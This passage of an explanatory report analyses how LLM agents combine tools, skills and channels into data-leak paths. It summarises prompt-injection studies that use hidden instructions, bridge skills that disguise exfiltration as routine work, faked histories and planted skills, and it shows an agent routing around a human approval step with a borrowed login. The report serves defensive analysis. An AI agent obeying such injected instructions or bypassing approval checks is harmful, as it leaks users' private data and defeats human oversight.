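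The labels are uncertain in other ways too. At the labelling stage, the model found 98.0% of the tools that the reviewers considered risky, and the reviewers judged 85.5% of its proposed roles correct. But they worked from the model's own summaries and reasoning, so they may have repeated some of its mistakes. At least one result also looks odd, since a table lists nine tools on a server for the news site Hacker News as exit tools and none as entry tools, while the text describes the server as a likely way in for an attacker.

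### Why 37 million combinations are not 37 million attacks

With the confirmed tools, there are 487 × 406 × 190 = 37,567,180 role assignments. This is a poor guide to the number of working attacks, mainly because no system contains all these tools. An agent with three entry tools, two private-data tools and two exit tools has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 assignments, whatever else is available in public directories. Some of those 12 may not work, because the output of one tool has to reach the next in a usable form and the model has to follow the injected instruction.

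Zhao and colleagues tested ten complete chains, running each one ten times. They chose popular tools for each role. For nine of the chains, they paired tools at random across servers, and for the tenth they used tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. For each chain, they published a page or message with a hidden instruction, had a user make a routine request that led the agent to it, and checked whether private data reached the attacker.

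Nine of the ten tool chains leaked data at least once. Zhao and colleagues count each of those nine as a success, but only 36 of the 100 trials leaked data. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, worked eight times out of ten. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a project-planning tool and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble connecting such unrelated tools in one task.

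The agent in these tests acted without asking for approval, which favours the attacker but is not unusual. Zhao and colleagues cite published usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let their agent act without approval.

They then tried the most successful chain with different models, five client programs and three wordings of the instruction. The following totals combine the trials for each model.

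| Model | Trials that leaked data | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 60 |

The tools were the same throughout, so having all three roles made a leak possible but did not guarantee it. The client program that runs the model can also matter. GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 trials in Codex and in only 3 of 60 trials in the other four clients, although Zhao and colleagues say that each model behaved similarly across clients. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked no data, but they were tested on only three fixed wordings, and an attacker who kept adjusting the text might do better.

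### How many flagged combinations are real risks

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared combined labels with human judgement. They studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. Their program searched the text and code of 1,520 skills for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. It then looked for ten forbidden combinations of these abilities.

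Of the 1,520 skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination of abilities on their own. These form 211,575 pairs, and 47,075 of those pairs (22.25%) contained at least one forbidden combination. Many pairs contained several, for a total of 78,878.

Two language models assessed a sample of 200 matches, 20 for each forbidden combination, and a person then checked every match. After weighting by how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of the matches are real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). For the most common combination, reading files and sending data, only 2 of the 20 sampled matches were real risks.

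Many of the false alarms probably come from the labels. When a language model labelled 50 of the skills again, its labels for reading files agreed with the program's barely more often than chance. The program could also count an ability that a skill's description only mentioned. Wang and colleagues took all 200 sampled matches from pairs that the program had flagged, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many real risks the program missed.

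An 18% hit rate can still be useful for a company with a few dozen matches to review. For a whole directory of skills, the same rate implies about 14,400 real risks and 64,500 false alarms.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether having a dangerous pair of skills makes a model more willing to do harm, and in their test it did not. They asked six models to download a program and run it, and changed only which skills the models were shown. The models agreed in 17 of 18 runs with no skills, 11 of 18 with a pair that had the necessary abilities, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. The runs used no real tools and recorded only what the models said they would do, so they do not show whether the action would have succeeded.

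### Chains with a step in the middle

A list of tool pairs leaves out skills that prepare data for the next step. *CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds chains from a source skill that reads something sensitive, a bridge skill that reformats it, and a terminal skill that sends, runs or stores it. In a data leak, for example, the bridge could reformat passwords from a settings file as an audit report.

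To find such chains, their program draws a graph in which an arrow joins two skills if the first produces something that the second can use. The weight of the arrow is the share of the second skill's inputs that the first can supply. If a skill needs a file and a database, and the skill before it supplies only a file, the weight is 1/2. The score of a chain is

score = (product of the arrow weights) × (risk of the source) × (risk of the terminal skill)

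where each risk is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. A chain with weights of 1 and 1/2 and high-risk skills at both ends scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. Taking the negative logarithm of each weight turns the product into a sum, so the program can use a standard method for finding shortest paths. It then drops chains that make little sense for the job in question.

Liu and colleagues tested these chains on 380 long work tasks in fields such as medicine, law and finance. Each task had a clean version, one with an injected instruction that named the skills, and one with an instruction that described only ordinary business steps. They ran the tasks on OpenClaw and a similar program, Nanobot, with four models. They used a language model to judge the results and checked its judgements.

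The version of the attack that named no skills is more realistic, because the attacker only needs to know what kind of work the victim does. Averaged over five types of harm, it succeeded in 12.1% to 45.8% of cases, depending on the model and platform. The highest rate for a single type was 71.1%, for data leaks with DeepSeek-V4 on OpenClaw. The agents often completed the chain without causing the harm, for example by preparing a message but not sending it. On Nanobot, DeepSeek-V4 completed 64.1% of the chains and caused the harm in 45.6% of cases.

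All the skills had individually passed the marketplace's own checks. Liu and colleagues then ran three skill scanners and removed every skill that a scanner flagged. The share of completed chains fell from 63.2% to between 31.6% and 40.8%. At least half of the chains therefore survived, but some chains contained a skill that at least one scanner flagged.

The most successful chains had three skills. With DeepSeek-V4 on Nanobot, the average success rate changed with length as follows.

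| Skills in the chain | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 35.2% | 55.4% | 37.8% | 33.6% | 21.8% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that one bridge makes the transfer look like routine work, while further steps add more places for the chain to fail. Their result counts against the assumption that every extra step makes an attack less likely. A search limited to pairs would also miss the chains that worked best. However, they tested only one model on one platform and, unlike Wang and colleagues, did not compare the result with runs in which the agent had no skills.

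### When the attacker is the user

In the STAC study, the attacker is a user who gives the agent one request at a time. Li and colleagues used language models to generate 483 attacks, each a chain of two to six tool calls. One model planned a chain in which every call except the last had to look harmless. Another ran the calls in a simulated system and corrected those that failed. A third wrote ordinary-looking requests to match the earlier calls. Finally, a model playing the attacker had up to three turns to get the tested agent to make the last call.

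The attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average across eight models, including GPT-4.1 and several Llama and Mistral models. Each model received an invented conversation in which the earlier tool calls had already happened, and had to decide only about the last one. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could also fake a conversation history, for example after taking over an account. Still, the 91.2% covers only the last step, and the success rate for a whole chain carried out from the beginning could be lower.

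The last tool call in a STAC attack can look harmful on its own, so some of these attacks are not combination harms in the strict sense. To test how much the earlier steps contributed, Li and colleagues asked the agents for the final action directly. That worked in 72.8% of 390 cases, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. The invented history of earlier steps helped, but the agents would have carried out most of the final actions without it.

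Attacks succeeded much less often with real tools. On 32 tasks with working file and browser servers, 35.5% of the full attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded, compared with 12.5% when the attacker had no prepared chain. The attacker in these tests could see only the tools' descriptions and had to discover everything else by using the tools.

Li and colleagues also tried telling the agent to weigh harms against benefits over the whole conversation before each call. With GPT-4.1, this reduced the attack success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the rate rose to 86.7% by the third attempt. With advice distilled from earlier attacks on the same systems, the third-attempt rate was lower, at 78.1%. Both defences relied on the agent to recognise the harm, so neither was a test of a fixed rule that blocks a dangerous sequence of calls outside the model.

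### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why checking agents separately is not enough. In its model, each agent has a set of capabilities, and rules define which capabilities together produce another. Some capabilities are forbidden. A set's closure is everything it can lead to, which a program can work out the same way MulVAL derives new facts. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

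His example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together produce f.

Suppose a rule allows f to be reached only when both u₁ and u₂ are present, and only f is forbidden. For instance, u₁ could be access to private data, u₂ the ability to send mail outside, and f a leak. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't use the rule, so each is safe, but together the two agents meet both conditions and can reach f. Two safe sets can therefore combine into an unsafe one. This could not happen if every rule had only one condition, because anything the pair could reach would already be reachable by one of them.

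At the support desk, a leak needs three tools, which the inventory labels as an entry tool, a private-data tool and an exit tool, and each agent supplies one. Every agent is safe alone and in any pair, so a company that tested all the pairs would still miss the leak.

The theorem is correct, but the idea is old. Schneier's attack trees had AND branches in 1999, and MulVAL's rules could require several facts at once. Spera cites neither, though he acknowledges that the same effect was known in logic programming and that security researchers had studied combined privileges for decades. He presents his contribution as the precise treatment of AI capabilities, along with several further theorems.

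Two of those theorems are wrong in the March 2026 version. According to one, new capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In Spera's own example, giving u₂ to an agent with no capabilities lets it reach one more capability, u₂ itself, but giving u₂ to an agent that already has u₁ lets it reach two more, u₂ and f.

This error also removes a guarantee that Spera derives from the theorem. He claims that always choosing the capability with the largest immediate gain achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. Suppose an agent can add two capabilities. Two of the available ones each unlock one more, so adding either gains 2. Another two unlock nothing separately but unlock ten more together. The method picks the first two and gains 4 capabilities, which is 33% of the 12 that the best choice gains.

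The other faulty theorem concerns minimal unsafe sets, which correspond to minimal attack sets. Spera claims that checking whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast for every large case. But his own closure method does it quickly:

1. Compute the closure of the whole set and check that it contains something forbidden.
2. Remove one member, compute the closure again and check that it contains nothing forbidden.
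3. Put that member back and repeat for each of the others.

A set of ten capabilities needs 11 closures, and the time for each grows in proportion to the size of the rule list. The claim could be true only if P equalled NP, which would give fast methods for many problems that computer scientists believe are hard. Spera's proof starts from the problem of checking whether a given hitting set is minimal and calls that coNP-complete, but removing one member at a time solves that problem quickly too. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take very long, because there may be exponentially many.

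The three-capability example also contradicts a lemma behind Spera's "safe audit surface", a map of what an agent could safely gain next. Under the lemma, any capability an agent can safely add must be the only missing condition of some rule. But an agent with no capabilities can safely add u₁ even though it lacks two conditions of the only rule. Spera's proof that the map is complete depends on this lemma.

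His data are weaker than the description of the method suggests. The paper describes four public datasets, but results for two are still pending. In the other two, 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This supports using AND conditions in models of agents, but the tasks were ordinary, so the figure does not measure how often combinations cause harm.

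Spera recommends listing all the minimal unsafe sets in advance and checking each new group of agents against the list. In his model, the analyst can get the same answer without the long list by putting all the agents' capabilities into one set and computing its closure once.

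## How the number of paths grows with agents, tools and steps

The support desk has three agents, six tools, two channels between agents and eight misuse paths. If the company expanded the desk, these numbers would grow at very different rates. Twenty agents that can all message one another have 380 channels, but there are at least 10 quadrillion routes between any two of them. That is too many to list, but a program can still work out quickly whether a given harm is possible without listing them.

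### More tools and more steps

If an attack takes r steps and the agents have k tools for each step, the attack tree has r × k leaves. It produces kʳ minimal attack sets, because the k choices at each step multiply.

| Tools per step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 leaves, 8 sets | 12 leaves, 64 sets | 20 leaves, 1,024 sets |
| 3 | 9 leaves, 27 sets | 18 leaves, 729 sets | 30 leaves, 59,049 sets |
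| 10 | 30 leaves, 1,000 sets | 60 leaves, 1,000,000 sets | 100 leaves, 10,000,000,000 sets |

The number of possible tool sets grows exponentially with the number of steps, but not with the number of tools. A leak from the support desk always takes three steps, so with k tools for each step there are k³ sets. Doubling the tools for each step makes that total eight times as large, while each further step multiplies it by k. The 37 million role assignments in the census by Zhao and colleagues are an example of k³ growth, with hundreds of tools for each of three roles.

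The total also depends on whether order and repetition count. A single agent that can call any of ten tools at each step has 10⁶ (1,000,000) possible sequences of six calls, but there are only 210 ways to choose six different tools from the ten if order is ignored. Most of the million sequences do no harm, and many of the harmful ones are not separate misuse paths because they contain calls that could be left out.

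### How the layout of the agents affects the number of routes

The number of routes depends more on which agents can message each other than on how many agents there are. The counts below cover routes on which no agent appears twice.

If the agents form a chain, there is one route from the first to the last, however long the chain is. If they all communicate through one central agent (a hub), there is also one route between any two of the others.

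Arranging agents in layers can produce many more routes than channels. Suppose a system has L layers of w agents, and each agent can pass work to every agent in the next layer. A route from the first layer to the last picks one agent in each layer, so there are wᴸ routes but only w² × (L − 1) channels. With three agents in each of four layers, there are 81 routes and 27 channels. A fifth layer would add nine channels and triple the routes to 243. If each agent in the four-layer system could use either of two tools for its step, there would be (3 × 2)⁴ = 1,296 misuse paths.

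The number of routes is largest when all n agents can message one another. To count the routes between two given agents, let m = n − 2 be the number of other agents. A route can skip all of them, pass through one of them (m choices), pass through two in some order (m × (m − 1) choices), and so on up to all m. The total is

1 + m + m(m − 1) + … + m!

With five agents, m is 3 and the total is 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16. There is also a shorter formula. Taking out the factor m! turns the sum into

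m! × (1/0! + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/m!)

The bracket is the beginning of the infinite series for e, the constant 2.718…, so the total is slightly less than e × m!. The difference is

1/(m + 1) + 1/((m + 1)(m + 2)) + …

which is less than 1/(m + 1) + 1/(m + 1)² + … = 1/m. The difference is therefore less than 1 whenever m is at least 1. For three or more agents, the number of routes is the whole part of e × (n − 2)!. Hassani (2006), in *Counting and Computing by e*, also uses e to count paths in networks of this kind, and OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the values.

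| Agents | Channels, n(n − 1) | Routes with at most two agents in between | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | 90 | 65 | 109,601 |
| 20 | 380 | 325 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |

At a million routes per second, a program would need about 550 years to list the routes for 20 agents.

Most of these routes are very long. About 37% pass through every agent in the system, and another 37% leave out only one. If the analyst allows at most two agents between the first and last, 20 agents have only 1 + 18 + (18 × 17) = 325 routes. The analyst needs a reason for such a limit, though, because longer chains aren't always less likely to succeed. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, chains of three skills succeeded more often than chains of two.

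The definition of a misuse path gives a better reason to leave out many long routes. If every agent can message every other and relays whatever it receives, removing an agent that only relays does not prevent the harm. Suppose each of the 20 agents has one entry tool, one private-data tool and one exit tool. A misuse path is then a choice of agent for each of the three steps, which gives 20³ = 8,000 paths.

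A relay matters if the direct message would fail. The receiving agent might accept tasks only from certain agents, or the agent in between might reword an instruction that the receiver would otherwise detect as an attack. In the experiment by Naik and colleagues, a weaker model paraphrased the injected text in this way. In either case, the analyst should include the relay as a necessary step.

### Hubs and shared memory

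When agents communicate only through a hub, there is a single route between two agents only if a route can't pass through the hub twice. In practice, routes often do. For example, if an orchestrator collects each agent's answer and gives it to the next agent, text could go through the orchestrator to a second agent, return, and go out again to a third. If routes can revisit the orchestrator but no other agent, 20 agents around it have as many routes between two of them as 20 agents that can all message one another.

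Shared memory has a similar effect and is easier to overlook. Twenty agents in a chain have 19 channels and one route from the first agent to the last. If the company gives them all read and write access to one memory, the data flow diagram gains a single store and 40 flows, two per agent. But any agent can now leave text for any other, so the memory connects all 380 ordered pairs of agents.

The size of the model depends on how the analyst records exchange through a shared resource. Gandhi and colleagues define the ATAG fact for this indirect exchange as naming one sending agent and one receiving agent, so a memory shared by 20 agents would take 380 facts. With the rules R1 to R4, the analyst could instead treat the memory as one more agent that passes on whatever it receives, and would then need only 40 facts.

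Restricting who can write to the memory greatly reduces the number of agent pairs it connects. If only two of the 20 agents can write, the memory connects 2 × 19 = 38 ordered pairs. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the layout of a system as a security control, because a harmful message spreads quickly when all agents are closely connected and more slowly when they are in separate groups.

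### Counting routes and finding one

Routes are easy to count when the channels form no loops. In the system with four layers of three agents, each agent in the first layer starts with a count of 1. Every other agent's count is the sum of the counts of the agents that can message it, so the counts per agent in the next three layers are 3, 9 and 27. Adding up the counts in the last layer gives 3 × 27 = 81 routes. The program processes each channel once and doesn't list the routes.

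Loops make counting routes much harder. To avoid counting a route that repeats an agent, the program has to track which agents each route has visited, and two routes that reach the same agent may have visited different ones. Valiant proved in 1979 that counting such routes in an arbitrary network is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a wide range of other counting problems. Nobody has found one. The formula with e works only because every agent has the same connections.

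A program can easily check whether any route exists, even with loops. It marks the starting agent, then every agent that one can message, then every agent those can message, and stops when it finds no new ones. How the text reached an agent doesn't matter, so the program checks each channel at most once. For 20 agents that can all message one another, this takes at most 380 checks.

### Why state graphs explode

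A system described by b yes-or-no facts can have up to 2ᵇ states, each a node in its state graph. For the support desk, MulVAL's method derived six facts, such as "Records has private data", so there are 2⁶ = 64 conceivable states. Only nine can occur, because most of the facts depend on others, as Sender can't have private data before Records does. The number of states becomes very large when many facts don't depend on one another, as with the ten documents that Records could fetch in any order.

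Sheyner and colleagues (2002), reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004), measured the size of state graphs for two small computer networks. The smaller had two target machines and four types of attack. The larger had two more machines, four more types of attack and several new vulnerabilities.

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
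| Yes-or-no facts | 91 | 229 |
| Conceivable states | about 2.5 × 10²⁷ | about 8.6 × 10⁶⁸ |
| States that can occur | 101 | 6,190 |
| Time | about 5 seconds | 2 hours |

The larger network's attack graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows. Checking the model took five minutes of the two hours, and building the graph took most of the rest. Ammann and colleagues cited these figures to support their view that attack graphs easily become too large to be practical. When Ou and colleagues tried Sheyner's program on a network of ten machines with five vulnerabilities each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with ten million arrows.

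### Why logical graphs stay small

The size of a logical graph depends on how many ways the program can fill in the blanks in each rule. Under the MulVAL rule with the most possibilities, an attacker who controls one machine can reach another if the network allows it. This rule has two blanks for machines, so the program can fill them in at most about N² ways for a network of N machines. Ou and colleagues use this to prove that the whole graph grows no faster than N².

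The tests used simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines. When every machine could reach every other, computing time grew faster than the square of the number of machines but more slowly than the cube. The graph for the largest network nearly filled the computer's one gigabyte of memory. When all traffic went through a central machine, the graph stayed the same size regardless of the number of machines, because the attacker could only go to the centre and from there to the target.

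The direct comparison with Sheyner's program was not quite fair, since MulVAL ran on a faster computer with more memory. But a slower computer wouldn't explain why the older program's running time grew exponentially.

The same calculation works for agents. Under R1 to R4, the number of rule nodes is at most

entry tools + private-data tools + exit tools + 2 × channels

Each channel counts twice because an agent can use it to pass on an instruction, private data or both. The support desk can therefore have at most 2 + 2 + 2 + (2 × 2) = 10 rule nodes. Its actual graph has nine because Reader never gets private data to pass on. Twenty agents that each have one tool for each role and can all message one another need at most 60 + 760 = 820 rule nodes and 41 derived facts.

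A small graph can contain a huge number of paths. An earlier version of MulVAL printed each attack path separately, and Ou and colleagues found that its output became enormous on a real network of only 20 machines.

The graph stays small under two conditions. First, the rules must be fixed in advance and each must involve only a few agents, since a rule with blanks for three agents could be applied in n³ ways. Second, the no-loss assumption must hold. If it fails, the analyst may need to track states, and no known method of doing so is fast for every large system.

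### Whether exponential growth makes full verification impossible

In a June 2026 survey of agents that change their own models, memory, tools or design, Lin and colleagues argue that the number of tool combinations grows exponentially with the size of the tool library, which makes exhaustive safety verification infeasible. They conclude that the risk of unsafe behaviour from unforeseen combinations can't be eliminated.

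The claim of exponential growth is correct if every possible set of tools counts. A library of 50 tools has 2⁵⁰ sets, or about 10¹⁵. But harms often need only a few tools. There are 19,600 ways to choose three tools out of 50, and 15.9 million ways to choose six. If the number of tools in an attack has a fixed limit, the growth is not exponential. However, the limit is hard to set, and an attacker could use a longer chain.

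The argument also assumes that an exhaustive check has to examine the combinations one by one. This is its weakest point, because a program can calculate once what the whole library leads to, as in Spera's model. Under the no-loss assumption, a smaller set of tools never lets an attacker do more, so if the whole library doesn't lead to the harm, no part of it does. One calculation can therefore rule out the harm for all 2⁵⁰ sets.

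This shortcut needs care when some tools are protective. A library that includes a filter to remove private data from outgoing mail might be safe, but unsafe without the filter. Lin and colleagues warn that agents that keep only their most efficient tools may discard such safeguards because they slow work down. An analyst who wants the result to cover every subset should therefore leave protective tools out of the calculation.

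A program that has to work with states can still succeed when the number of conceivable states is huge. The five-minute check in the 2002 paper covered a model with about 10⁶⁹ conceivable states, of which only 6,190 could occur, and the program used a compact way of representing many states at once. The ten-machine network shows that this approach can also fail quickly, so the number of conceivable states is a poor guide to whether a check will succeed.

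Lin and colleagues support their claim with an earlier study of tool-using agents. According to their summary, even the safest agents in it had potentially severe failures 23.9% of the time. That is evidence that combinations of tools cause harm, but a failure rate doesn't measure whether anyone could check every combination. They also call the explosion of combinations unique to agents that develop their own tools, but a fixed library of 50 tools chosen by people has as many combinations as a library of 50 tools developed by an agent.

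Their conclusion is much stronger if verification means testing real agents. Whether a model obeys an injected instruction depends on the wording, the task and the other text it has read, so it can't be calculated from a list of tools. Exhaustive testing is infeasible even for small libraries. Testing every set of three tools from a library of 50, with ten runs per set, would take 196,000 trials and cover only one wording of the attack.

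The calculation also depends on correct descriptions of the tools, which are harder to get when agents write new tools themselves. But some of the remedies that Lin and colleagues propose don't require a list of combinations, such as safety rules that the agents can't change and more research into formal verification. For example, a rule that blocks emails containing customer data from going to unknown addresses applies to each message regardless of which tools produced it.

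### Blocking sets

Useful systems often need tools for all three roles, so a leak is often possible. Blocking sets help the company decide what to remove or restrict.

If the company can remove only tools, the support desk has three minimal blocking sets:

- read_inbox and fetch_page
- query_customers and read_files
- send_mail and post_web

Three blocking sets each consist of both tools for one role. Every other blocking set must contain one of these three, because a misuse path remains if every role still has at least one tool.

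Blocking sets can be much easier to list than attacks. With k tools per role, there are k³ minimal attack sets but still only three minimal blocking sets, each with k tools. The reverse can also happen. If ten separate attacks each need two tools, and no two attacks share a tool, the company has to remove one tool from each pair, which it can do in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways.

A minimal blocking set contains nothing unnecessary, but a smaller one may exist. If Records had a third private-data tool, the three private-data tools would form a minimal blocking set, even though removing just the two exit tools would also be enough.

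An analyst can easily find a minimal blocking set by removing every tool from the model, then putting them back one at a time and leaving out any that makes the harm possible again. For the support desk, read_inbox, fetch_page, query_customers and read_files can all go back, because the model has no exit tool yet. Putting back either send_mail or post_web would allow a leak, so these two form the blocking set. A different order could produce one of the other two sets.

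The 2002 paper that Longstaff and Wing reprint gives a similar procedure that works in the opposite direction. The procedure removes attacks one at a time until the harm is impossible, but the paper wrongly claims that the set of removed attacks is minimal. On the support desk's tools, the procedure could remove read_inbox, then query_customers, then fetch_page. This blocks every path, but removing query_customers was unnecessary. Putting the removed tools back one at a time, as above, would correct the mistake without adding much work.

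### Finding the smallest blocking set

The smallest blocking set is also easy to find in a plain graph, where each step depends on only one earlier step and each removal affects only one place. In such a graph, the smallest number of channels that separates two agents equals the largest number of routes between them that share no channel. Standard methods find both numbers quickly. If 20 agents can all message one another, any two of them are joined by 19 routes that share no channel, one direct and 18 that each pass through a different third agent. The smallest blocking set therefore has 19 channels, and removing all those that lead out of the first agent stops all 1.7 × 10¹⁶ routes to the second.

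The problem becomes NP-hard when attacks have AND conditions, even if every attack needs only two tools. For example, an analyst might want to remove as few skills as possible so that none of the 47,075 dangerous pairs flagged by Wang and colleagues' program is left. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Attacks that need more tools lead to the more general minimum hitting set problem.

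Finding the smallest set of attack types to prevent is hard even without AND conditions. The 2002 paper proves this for state graphs, where each arrow depends only on the state before it. One type of attack can appear on many arrows, so preventing it removes all of them at once, and methods for plain graphs don't account for that. Withdrawing send_mail from every agent that has it would likewise affect many places in the graph.

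In a small system with 20 removable tools, a program can try all 1,048,576 possible sets. For larger systems, a greedy method repeatedly removes the tool that appears in the most remaining attack paths. In the support desk, every tool appears in four of the eight paths, so the method might start with read_inbox. The four remaining paths all use fetch_page, so it removes that next, and the two tools form a smallest blocking set. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* also gives a greedy approximate method, with a proven limit on how far its result can be from the best one.

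The greedy method as described here needs a list of attacks, which may be too long to produce. The analyst can instead find any one remaining attack, remove all its tools, and repeat until the harm is impossible. The attacks found share no tools, so every blocking set must include at least one tool from each. If no attack needs more than three tools, the result is at most three times as large as the smallest blocking set. For the support desk, the method might find Path 1 and then Path 8, and remove all six tools when two would be enough. The analyst can then put tools back one at a time, leaving out only those that would make the harm possible again.

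The smallest blocking set may not be the best choice for the company. All three minimal sets for the support desk contain two tools, but removing both exit tools would stop the desk from answering customers. The analyst can give each tool a weight that reflects how much the company needs it and look for the blocking set with the lowest total weight. This is at least as hard as finding the smallest blocking set, which is the special case where all tools have the same weight.

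## Permissions and channels that change while the system runs

A blocking set stops every path in the analyst's model, but agents can change the system after the analyst has finished. They can start other agents, install tools, hand over login details, write to memory that lasts between jobs, and edit the files that configure other agents. Any of these changes can add a permission or a channel that the diagram doesn't show.

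An analyst who lists only the tools present on the first day will miss any added later. OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the MATRA example, loads plugins while it runs, and Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming OpenClaw* that it does so without strict integrity checks. In one of their case studies, a planted skill silently replaced a legitimate one, so a harmless request produced the attacker's output. They also cite an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed tools.

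### How Records stops needing Sender

Suppose the company has read the list of eight paths and now has a person approve everything that Sender mails or posts. All eight paths go through Sender, so the company considers the leak closed. The system then changes:

1. The company adds a setting that lets Records borrow Sender's mail login when an answer is too large for a ticket.
2. A customer asks for ten years of bills. Records borrows the login and mails the bills itself.
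3. Nobody has told Records to delete the login afterwards, so it stays in the agent's lasting memory.
4. A week later, an outsider's mail asks for all customers' addresses. Reader passes the request on, Records runs query_customers, and Records mails out the result with the borrowed login.

The person who approves Sender's messages never sees this message. Records can take the instruction from either of Reader's two tools, get the data with either of its own two tools, and send the data in one way, so there are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 new paths.

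| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that end at Sender | 8 | 8 |
| Paths that end at Records | 0 | 4 |
| All paths | 8 | 12 |
| Routes | 1 | 2 |
| Paths that avoid the approval step | 0 | 4 |
| Fewest agents that must obey the instruction | 3 | 2 |

The change adds one fact, `exit(records, send_mail)`, and one rule node to the attack graph. Sender's two exit tools no longer form a blocking set, because the company would also have to take the mail login away from Records.

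### The access matrix

Computer scientists asked in the 1970s whether a permission could ever reach someone who should not have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied the question with an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (anything that can act) and a column for each object (anything that a subject can act on). Subjects are objects too. Each cell contains the rights that the subject has over the object. Here is part of the matrix for the support desk after the company adds the new setting:

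| | Records | Sender | Customer database | Mail account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Records** | | borrow | read | |
| **Sender** | | | | send |

Rights change only through commands. A command can first test whether certain rights are present, and then carries out a series of basic operations. There are six of these: enter a right, delete a right, create a subject or an object, and destroy a subject or an object. The new setting corresponds to this command:

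```
command BORROW(a, b, account)
  if borrow in (a, b) and send in (b, account)
  then enter send into (a, account)
```

When Records runs the command on Sender, the right "send" is added to the cell for Records and the mail account. The safety question is whether a sequence of commands, of any length, can add a given right to a cell that lacked it.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, show that the word "before" is ambiguous. The 1976 definition compares each matrix with the one immediately before it, so if the company took the mail login away from Sender and later gave it back, that would count as a leak. Tripunitara and Li argue that comparing with the starting matrix is more natural. They also correct two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main result holds under both readings. It also holds for the company's narrower question of whether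 a particular agent can ever get a particular right.

### Why no program can answer for every system

That main result is that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every possible system. Harrison and colleagues proved this by building a computer out of permissions. They used a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The tape can grow without limit. The access matrix imitates it as follows:

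- Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- A subject has a right over itself that stands for the symbol in its cell.
- The subject at the machine's current position has another right over itself, which stands for the machine's current state.
- Each move of the machine is a command that tests for the current state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones.
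- When the machine moves past the last cell, the command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. No program can predict for every machine whether it will reach its final state, so no program can decide safety for every system of permissions.

Despite the proof, it may still be possible to determine whether a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to checking whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous, which is also undecidable in general, although people routinely settle the question for the languages they use. They saw the practical task as finding restrictions that make safety decidable and still fit real systems.

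### The take-grant model

One such restriction is the take-grant model, which fixes the commands in advance. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a graph in which an arrow from one party to another carries a set of rights. There are four rules for changing rights:

- **Take:** a subject with the take right over someone can copy any right that party has.
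- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over someone can give that party any right of its own.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new party and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

The "borrow" right is a narrow form of take. If the company made it a full take right, Records could copy everything that Sender may do. It's less obvious that Sender could then also get Records' access to the customer database:

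1. Sender creates a shared file and gives itself take and grant rights over it.
2. Records takes the grant right over that file from Sender.
3. Records grants the file its right to read the database.
4. Sender takes that right from the file.

A take or grant link between two subjects who cooperate therefore works in both directions. Subjects joined by such links form what Bishop calls an island, and any right that one of them has can reach all the others. Rights can also cross between islands over certain chains of links through passive objects. A program can determine whether a right can reach an agent just by checking how the islands connect. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even if agents can create any number of new agents. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) describes an early method of this kind.

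The eight paths are based on the worst-case assumption that every agent obeys an injected instruction. The assumption that everyone cooperates matches that worst case, though it may look too pessimistic.

Bishop also separates the movement of rights from the movement of information. Under his "pass" rule, someone who can read from one place and write to another can carry information between them without anyone gaining a right. Records does this whenever it puts a customer's details into a ticket for Sender, so all eight of the original paths could remain even if a company proved that no permission will ever spread.

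### What makes the question answerable for agents

Several other restrictions between the general case and take-grant have known answers. Bishop reports other researchers' answers for the restrictions on deletion and on parents and children.

| Restriction | Can a program always answer? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Nothing is ever deleted, and each command tests at most two conditions | No |
| Nothing is ever deleted, and each command tests at most one condition | Yes |
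| Each command performs one operation | Yes |
| Nothing new is ever created | Yes, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every large system |
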